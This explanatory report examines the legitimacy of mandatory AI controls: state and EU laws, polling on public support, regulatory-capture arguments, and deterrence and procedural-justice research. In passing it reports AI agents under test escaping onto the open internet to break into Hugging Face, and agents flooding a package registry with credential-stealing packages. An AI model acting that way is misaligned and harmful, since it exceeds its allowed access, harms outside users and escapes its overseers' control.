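# Public legitimacy of mandatory AI controls and even-handed enforcement

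## What mandatory AI controls are and what it means for them to be legitimate

A mandatory AI control is a duty or restriction on developing, releasing or using artificial intelligence that the state can enforce, such as a legal duty to report a dangerous incident or an order to take a model off the market. These controls have multiplied since 2025 in the European Union and a few American states. They apply mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Pressure for more controls rose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Lawmakers in Washington have been debating stronger controls since then, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

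A lawful, carefully drafted control can still meet resistance. Firms can interpret a reporting duty as narrowly as its wording allows, users can switch to a model the rule does not cover, and voters can turn against the officials who made it. Narrow interpretation is a particular risk for AI regulators, because the developer is usually the first to know of a failure and may be the only one. The success of a control therefore depends largely on whether those affected believe the authority has the right to make the rule, and on whether it actually does.

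### What the measures demand and who bears them

Compulsory measures differ most in what they require of a developer. A reporting duty requires information after something has gone wrong. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer has fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* The developer bears the work and embarrassment of reporting, and most users will never notice.

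A publication duty covers ordinary conduct as well as accidents. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must also report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. Complying takes staff time and means giving up some commercial secrecy, but the developer still decides what to build and when to release it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that favours transparency over regulatory control. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model off in an emergency.

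An audit duty requires a developer to give an outsider access to its internal materials. Illinois became the first American state to impose one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must show its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and that the auditor must report on whether the developer substantially complied. The developer pays for the audit and gives up some confidentiality. Users may also be affected, through higher prices or a later release.

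The weak point of audits is independence, because the audited firm hires the auditor. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports both this remark and a proposal by experts advising the governor that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

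Delay and withdrawal are the heaviest demands. The developer loses revenue, and people who had built their work around the model lose access to it, sometimes overnight. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was one such demand. California has no such power now, but the same experts want it to. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises their proposal. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, pending court review. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what happened.

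### The rules in force in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main demands | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, report before release, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if the threat is imminent) | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
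| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Testing, risk reduction, security, reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
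| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | A voluntary scheme for early government access to models | In force; creates no licensing duty |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies, by promise only | Safety team, external auditor and roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

The state laws are similar by design. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*), so a future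 federal rule could govern incident reporting without a dispute over which law prevails.

California's rules are the most likely to change soon. To prepare for auditing, Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations he released on 18 November go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists among them baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing through training and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would also fall from fifteen days to 48 hours. The recommendations won't be binding unless the legislature acts, and members can't introduce bills until 7 December.

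Penalties vary widely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined.

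The scope of the European duty to report serious incidents is less certain than these powers suggest. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* traces the uncertainty to legislators defining "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose, then adding a chapter on general-purpose models without adapting the definition. The Commission's interpretation and the voluntary Code of Practice both extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

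Few federal mandates are aimed at AI as such. Section 3(c) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June, provides that nothing in that section authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This does not forbid Congress or an agency to act on some other basis, so the order is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing it is often taken to be. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged. The order also creates a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

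The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to receive the reports. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Dates were set only on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

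The Accord is therefore not a mandatory control, though the distinction is less clear than it looks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders of the task force warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and that one of them began to plan a reporting system. General law also covers some of the companies' promises. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that misrepresents the safety of its products, and a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. But CNA explains that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if there was no breach and no customer was injured. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would impose audits, incident reports or shutdown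 mechanisms, but none has become law, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November.

### Normative and perceived legitimacy

Calling a rule legitimate can mean two different things. Normative legitimacy means that an authority has the right to make the rule, by a stated moral or legal standard. Perceived legitimacy means that the people affected believe the authority has that right and that they ought to obey. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot settle whether a rule is normatively legitimate. A rule can have one kind without the other. For example, a popular shutdown order might exceed the powers of the official who signed it, and half the country might see a well-founded audit duty as a favour to large companies.

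In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the British political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it passes three tests. Those who hold it must have acquired it and must use it according to established rules. Those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share about where authority rightly comes from and what ends it should serve. And the subordinate must have expressed consent through some recognisable act, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing an agreement. Beetham calls power that breaches the rules illegitimate, a lack of shared justification a "legitimacy deficit", and the public withdrawal of consent "delegitimation". He objects to the sociologist Max Weber's influential account of political authority, which rests on belief alone, because it reduces the subject to counting opinions and leaves out people's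 reasons for holding them.

Legality is the easiest of the three to check, but legal disputes can take a long time to settle. In March 2026 the US defence department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk, after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. LawAI has argued that the majority misread the statute. The exclusion is a purchasing decision rather than a mandatory AI control, but a contested shutdown order could spend just as long in the courts while the model stayed off.

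AI controls in the United States are weakest on shared justification. Newsom's advisers base their case on the danger of catastrophe and of losing control over AI systems, while Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Someone who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to see a shutdown power as protection, however carefully the legislature drafts it. There is still some common ground, since the Accord that Trump signed calls for controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps".

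Firms' consent is easy to observe because they sign codes and accords and testify for or against bills. How strongly a signature indicates consent depends on whether the firm could have refused. If a company joins a voluntary accord while officials warn that they will not tolerate delay, it has formally consented, but an observer may fairly give that consent less weight.

Passing all three tests does not prove normative legitimacy in the strict sense. A society can share a false belief, and a rule built on that belief would satisfy Beetham's second test and still be unjust. The tests are useful because they direct attention to things one can examine, such as statutes, public reasons and acts of consent, and because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For example, better legal drafting will not resolve a disagreement about whether the danger exists.

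### Support, acceptance and compliance

Perceived legitimacy is also easy to confuse with support, acceptance and compliance, which it may help to produce. Support is a favourable view of a rule, such as polls record. Acceptance is willingness to live with the rule once it applies. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, as when a firm files a report or a user stops using a model. People may comply out of fear or habit without thinking the rule legitimate.

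OpenAI's record on incident reporting shows that a company's support for a rule can differ from its acceptance of it. OpenAI has called for common global standards for such reports, which is support. It signed the European Code of Practice and told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which looks like acceptance. Yet it did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that the duty's unclear scope may be part of the reason, so the missing report does not establish a breach. Still, a poll would have counted OpenAI as a supporter of incident reporting, while the AI Office would have had no report of the episode from the company. Conversely, a trade association may oppose a bill until the final vote, and its members may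 then file every report on time.

### Whose acceptance matters

The general public bears little of the direct cost of these controls, but it decides whether they survive politically. CalMatters connects Newsom's move from vetoing a kill switch in 2024 to seeking one in 2026 with growing public alarm about AI. A rule that people support only out of alarm may lose that support when the news changes and the alarm fades.

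The regulated firms matter because they hold the information, and they do not all take the same position. When SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. A developer's endorsement shows that at least one firm can accept the rule. It may also suggest that the rule suits that firm better than its rivals, so a sceptical public gives the endorsement less weight than the firm might hope.

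Users who lose access are the easiest to overlook. A reporting duty barely affects them, but an order to withdraw a model can hurt them more than it hurts the developer, which may have other models to sell. Some may rely on the model for security. The June executive order, for example, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. A hospital that defended its network with such a model would have a strong interest in how quickly a withdrawal order took effect and whether a replacement was ready. As UA.News describes the California proposal, the developer is the one who may challenge a shutdown order in court.

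## How far the public supports compulsory AI rules, and whose motives it suspects

Large majorities in the United States and several other countries tell pollsters they want governments to regulate AI. Support falls when a question specifies who would hold the power or which company would be subject to it. Many people also doubt that AI companies mean well when they ask for rules. Support for regulation in general is therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a particular order against a particular firm.

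### An experiment in seven countries

Someone who supports a government agency for AI safety may care mainly about safety or mainly about having the government in charge, and an ordinary poll question about that proposal can't show which. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, separated these preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Dynata, an online survey panel company, put the questions to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

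Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a reach (national or international). Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. The features were assigned at random, so the safety and innovation proposals had about the same mix of authors and reach, and any overall preference for the safety proposals can be attributed to their purpose.

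People preferred proposals meant to improve safety by 12 percentage points, choosing them about 56 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for proposals with another purpose. This understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about three times in five. People also preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, but each of those gaps was only about a quarter as large.

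Respondents in all seven countries favoured safety, though the gap was modest in India and too small in China to rule out chance. They disagreed more about who should write the rules. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Five of the seven publics favoured international over national rules, but those of the two leading AI powers did not. Chinese respondents favoured national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build an international regime on public demand.

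The preference for government was fragile. It averaged only about three points, and it was three to four points stronger in the second and third subject areas a respondent reached than in the first, so people seem to have started with almost no preference and acquired one as they went along. On AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference. The preference for safety did not depend on the order of the questions.

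Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these advantages. The advantaged group's preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government authorship about 8.6 points stronger. Officials who draft AI rules tend to have all three advantages, so they may misjudge what the wider public will accept if they rely on their instincts.

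The experiment is better evidence of what people want AI rules to achieve than of how binding they want those rules to be. Respondents considered who would develop a regulation, but a government can also develop a voluntary code. No proposal mentioned penalties, inspections or product withdrawals.

### American polls on compulsion

American pollsters have asked about compulsion more directly. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) in June 2026, while the government and Anthropic were in dispute over the order to withdraw two of the company's models. Verasight names no outside sponsor for the survey. Eighty-one per cent would let the government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, with Democrats and Republicans only three points apart. When asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about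 safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent chose the companies, and the rest chose neither.

The wording probably accounts for much of the fall from 81 to 49 per cent. In the question about blocking a release, someone has already found a risk. In a real dispute, the government and the developer disagree about whether the risk exists, so 49 per cent is the better guide to public support for a contested withdrawal order.

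Other organisations, some with a stake in the answer, have found majorities on related questions. Anthropic (2026) paid for a survey of almost 52,000 people, and the results suit the company, which proposes mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, the think tank that published it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the September results from a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) presents a survey by a climate journalism centre at the University of Southern California (USC). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*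 (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a polling group that also publishes advice on political messaging.

| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | When and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with fieldwork by YouGov | November–December 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | 71% want government involved in developing and regulating AI |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute itself | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | 65% prefer required review of the most capable models, 22% voluntary review |
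| Verasight | Verasight; no outside sponsor named | 18–29 June 2026; 1,690 adults | 81% would let government block a risky system |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | The Associated Press and NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator Research | Navigator Research | October 2026; American adults | 66% want more regulation, 12% less |
| USC, in Millman | A USC centre for climate journalism | October 2026; 2,980 adults | 76% say government does too little to regulate AI |

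Democrats and Republicans differ most when they are asked to judge the present government. In the USC survey, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little. But when the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release, a question that did not require judging the Trump administration, 72 per cent of each party supported it.

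Americans agree much less about who should do the regulating. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 61 per cent wanted some part of government in charge, whether state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) or the president (11 per cent). The industry was the most common single choice, at 28 per cent, but the question split government into several options.

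When polls offer the option, people often trust independent experts over government and industry to oversee AI. Independent experts came first in Navigator Research's poll, where 48 per cent put them among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, against 33 per cent for a new federal agency and 21 per cent for AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent trusted independent experts with decisions about AI, 20 per cent the federal government and 15 per cent AI companies. Thirty-nine per cent of AP-NORC's respondents said neither political party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. A control under which independent experts assess the danger and officials act on their findings would fit these answers better than one that leaves the judgement to a politician. Experts cannot compel anyone, though, so a state authority would still have to issue the order and defend it.

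### Why the support may be weaker than it looks

General questions tend to draw more support than specific ones. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent of respondents wanted the government involved in AI. But when the company asked about eight areas separately, majorities supported more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy (56 per cent) and child safety (52 per cent).

Support also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory standards, which the question linked to preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. It was lowest when they were asked only about national-security testing. The institute's most quoted result, that 86 per cent want a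 guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, came from asking people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. The statement did not specify how the switch would work or who would operate it.

Naming a politician can also change support for a proposal. Verasight asked respondents about a bill to transfer half the stock of AI companies to a public fund, and told a random subset that it was Senator Bernie Sanders's idea. Republican support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. A shutdown power might similarly lose support if voters came to associate it with one politician.

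Few of these questions ask respondents to give anything up. Pollsters do mention competition with China, and respondents usually still favor caution. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that most Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also think the country must develop AI faster than China does. Those wishes conflict, and a compulsory delay would force people to choose between them.

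Losing a model they work with, or waiting longer for a medical advance, would affect people more personally. Nearly half of Anthropic's respondents put curing diseases such as cancer among their three greatest hopes for AI. So far, the people with most to lose from a withdrawal want regulation about as much as everyone else does. In the USC survey, 73 per cent of daily AI users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76 per cent of all adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even among people who expect AI's impact to be very positive, 43 per cent think the government has done too little. The questions were general, however, and users might feel differently if their own model disappeared overnight.

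Public support for compulsory AI rules has little political force while people care more about other issues. Navigator Research found that in December 2025 only 7 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. That share rose to 21 per cent by October 2026, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tracked. Inflation stood at 61 per cent, jobs and the economy at 44 and health care at 41.

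Evidence from the November 2026 midterm elections seems to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though naming data centres in the question makes them easier to call important than they would be in a long list of issues. Voters did act on the concern, approving limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

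Those votes show that Americans will impose binding limits on the industry when they feel its effects locally, but they are weaker evidence that the public wants audits or incident reports. In the August survey of 1,000 adults that Talking Points Memo describes, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their community. When asked why, 28 per cent of respondents gave environmental reasons, 15 per cent worried about their quality of life, and only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A developer could satisfy many of these objectors by building elsewhere, without changing how it tests its models.

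The share of Americans wanting more AI regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026 in Navigator Research's polling. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024. Support for regulation seems to depend on alarm about AI. In the seven-country experiment, how risky people thought AI was predicted their support for regulation, while their political ideology and trust in government did not. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where attitudes have responded strongly to accidents. If controls prevent accidents, public support for them might therefore fall.

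New rules may also change how much regulation people demand. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government's press office commissioned in 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether respondents considered the EU's planned rules adequate. A fall in demand for more regulation might therefore mean only that people are content with the rules they have. Polls on whether the government does "too little" can't show whether people are content or have lost interest.

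### When the government coerces a named company

Support for compulsion was lowest in a poll about a real dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026. The defence department was then threatening Anthropic over its usage restrictions, and later excluded the company from its supply chain over the same restrictions. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, 35 per cent supported it and 20 per cent were unsure.

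This result and Verasight's 81 per cent concern different powers, so comparing them does not show that Americans changed their minds between February and June. The emergency laws would have made a company drop its own restrictions, whereas the power to block a release adds one. In the ITIF poll, 67 per cent thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used, even when the government wants otherwise. The two polls are consistent if many people side with whichever party wants to restrict AI. On that reading, respondents were not expressing a general view about whether government should be able to compel firms, and a lawmaker who cites the 81 per cent as a mandate for every kind of coercion overstates the finding.

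Fifty-four per cent of Republicans supported the emergency laws and 57 per cent of Democrats opposed them, a far wider partisan split than on any safety measure in the June polls. Part of the reason may be that national security divides the parties in its own way. But the question also involved a particular administration and company, as any real enforcement action will.

Polling on the Anthropic dispute also comes closest to addressing whether enforcement is fair. Among people who had heard of the dispute, half said penalising the company was government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent, while 35 per cent said it was necessary for national security. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see overreach, by 57 per cent to 39. Respondents did not consider whether the government would have treated a comparable company the same way, as even-handed enforcement would require. Most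 of the public had hardly formed a view, since 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

People who want regulation do not necessarily believe the companies that ask for it. Only 9 per cent of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies. Almost half gave neither answer, so suspicion was far more common than trust but was not the majority view.

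The AI companies' conduct gives people some reason for caution. Their leaders said this autumn that governments could play a crucial part in supervising AI, but the accord they signed in September is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Distrust also extends beyond AI companies. In the USC survey, 71 per cent of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59 per cent said the same of the national government.

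Distrust of AI companies does not appear to turn people against regulation, even when a company has proposed it. Anthropic proposes independent testing and a power to block dangerous systems. In Verasight's poll, 89 per cent backed requiring independent review and 81 per cent backed the power to block. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Suspicion seems more likely to affect views on the details, such as who chooses the auditor and which firms the rule covers, because a company could use these to turn a popular rule to its own advantage.

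### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to serve the firms they are meant to govern. The argument that AI regulation is an example starts from the fact that leading developers ask for rules. Complying with rules has fixed costs, for lawyers, auditors and security staff, which take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. Some smaller rivals will therefore grow more slowly, sell themselves to a larger company or never start, which entrenches the firms that asked for the rules.

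Some leading AI firms ask for rules, but others spend heavily to prevent them. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (ynet, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, puts Anthropic's contributions to groups linked to the pro-regulation network Public First at about $40 million. Another political network, Leading the Future, opposes many state AI rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. If compulsory rules reliably protected every leading developer, Brockman would have little reason to pay for a campaign against them. The rules could still favour Anthropic over OpenAI, for example if Anthropic already did most of what a law required, so the split weakens the argument that rules protect leading developers but does not refute it.

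The claim about costs depends on whom a rule covers. The state laws reserve their fullest duties for large developers, which in California means those above the $500 million revenue threshold. Those duties do not apply to a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, or to a small laboratory that trains modest models. The objection about costs therefore largely fails for such firms, at least while legislators leave the thresholds where they are.

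Exempting smaller companies doesn't help a company just above the threshold. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 0.01 per cent for one with $20 billion. A growing challenger would start paying for audits just as it began to threaten the leaders. But an audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so it is unlikely to decide which companies survive. Longer delays before release could matter far more, since a company with one model to sell loses more by waiting than a company with ten.

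Thresholds can also serve the firms by making a rule too weak. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, argued in 2023 that OpenAI called for regulation only of general intelligence or of models above some threshold, which excluded everything it already sold. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports this criticism and West's view that companies back modest measures to head off bolder ones. Her concern is that a rule will place almost no burden on the leading firms, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that rules burden their rivals. SB 53 is mixed evidence for West's view. It applies to frontier models on the market now, but it is also much milder than the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

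The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups are among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold. Neither man was neutral, since Sacks had made a career of investing in start-ups and Amodei was defending a law that Anthropic had backed.

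Amodei's reply addresses the harm to start-ups better than the accusation of fear-mongering. If the dangers are exaggerated, a rule that binds only the largest firms still burdens them for no purpose, and a company that publicises the dangers might gain influence or customers. Answering the accusation of fear-mongering requires evidence about the dangers from sources other than the company under suspicion. The break-in at Hugging Face provides some, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

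Sacks also objected to having separate laws in each state. Thresholds do less to address this objection, because a developer large enough to be covered may have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois at once. A single federal law would be cheaper to follow, but few voters want states barred from acting until one passes. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 per cent would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

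Even if the whole argument about costs and competition were correct, a rule could still protect the public. A duty to report dangerous incidents, for example, can benefit a large firm and also give officials a warning they would otherwise miss. A firm's motive does affect how much weight its advice deserves where its interest and the public's diverge. A legislature that starts from a developer's proposal has good reason to get and publish its own estimate of what compliance would cost firms above and below the threshold.

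## Why people and firms comply: penalties, fair procedure and the conduct of others

A firm that cares only about money complies with a rule when compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The fines in California's SB 53 are often too small to make compliance the cheaper choice, so a developer that complies probably has some other reason. Research on drivers, farmers, taxpayers and factories suggests that people may obey an authority more readily if they think it is fair, and that they obey a rule more readily if they see others obeying it. The second reason probably matters more to AI developers, because they compete directly with one another.

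### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in 1968. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that the authority detects a violation, and F the penalty. A firm that wants only to keep its costs down complies when C is less than the expected penalty, p × F.

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so with an assumed 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $0.5 million. A firm at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the expected penalty equals about nine hours of revenue.

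Revenue is only a rough guide, because the firm will compare the penalty with what it gains from the violation. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to that firm's revenue, or about $137,000 a day. If skipping a safety report let the firm release the model four days sooner, it would take in about $548,000 more, slightly above the expected penalty. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the same proportional increase would be about $5.5 million a day, so releasing the model just over two hours sooner would cover the expected penalty.

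A fine that grows with the firm changes the result. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for the larger developer, and the expected penalty at the same odds would be $300 million. A firm that is caught can also lose customers and government contracts, and F should include those losses. If they came to $20 million, California's fine would be less than a twentieth of F.

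People seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. In his review *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler ranks the certainty of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. He concludes that deterrence often works but its effects are usually weak. In a study of drug laws by Robert MacCoun, for example, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use.

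Under AI rules, the certainty of a penalty is also harder to raise than its size, because only the developer may know of an incident. If outsiders discovered one unreported incident in twenty, the expected penalty for keeping quiet would fall to $50,000. In theory, a tenfold increase in the fine would make up the difference. Audits and protection for employees who report concerns would instead raise the chance of detection, which the research on individuals suggests is a better use of effort.

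### Tyler's theory of procedural justice

If fear of punishment explains so little, most ordinary obedience must have another cause. According to *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argues that people obey mainly because they think the law is morally right or the authority legitimate. In his account, they think the authority legitimate largely because it follows fair procedures. They judge a procedure by more than its result, giving particular weight to whether they had a chance to speak.

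Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes decisions. Researchers usually divide it into voice (a chance to be heard), neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

Tyler tested the theory in Chicago. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents and asked what they thought of the police and courts and whether they obeyed the law. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again. To study the effect of personal experience, Tyler used only those who had dealt with the police or courts and had something at stake, which left 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second.

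Tyler reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that moral views had the strongest influence on obedience, followed by legitimacy and, last, the perceived risk of punishment. Tyler also interviewed people at Chicago's traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up. These defendants paid no fine and got no record, but they were angry because they had wanted a hearing.

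Interviewing the same people twice made the study stronger than a single survey. Hamilton still warned that several causal models can fit such data, and that replication was most needed for the repeat-interview results, which rest on the smallest samples. The study also relied on what people were willing to tell an interviewer about breaking the law.

### Trials of fairer policing

Field experiments offer a better test, because researchers assign the fairer treatment at random. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) describes the first one on roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomly divided 60 roadblocks into two equal groups. Officers in one group carried out the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. Officers in the other group told drivers that the police had stopped them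 at random, explained the dangers of drink-driving, asked for their views and thanked them.

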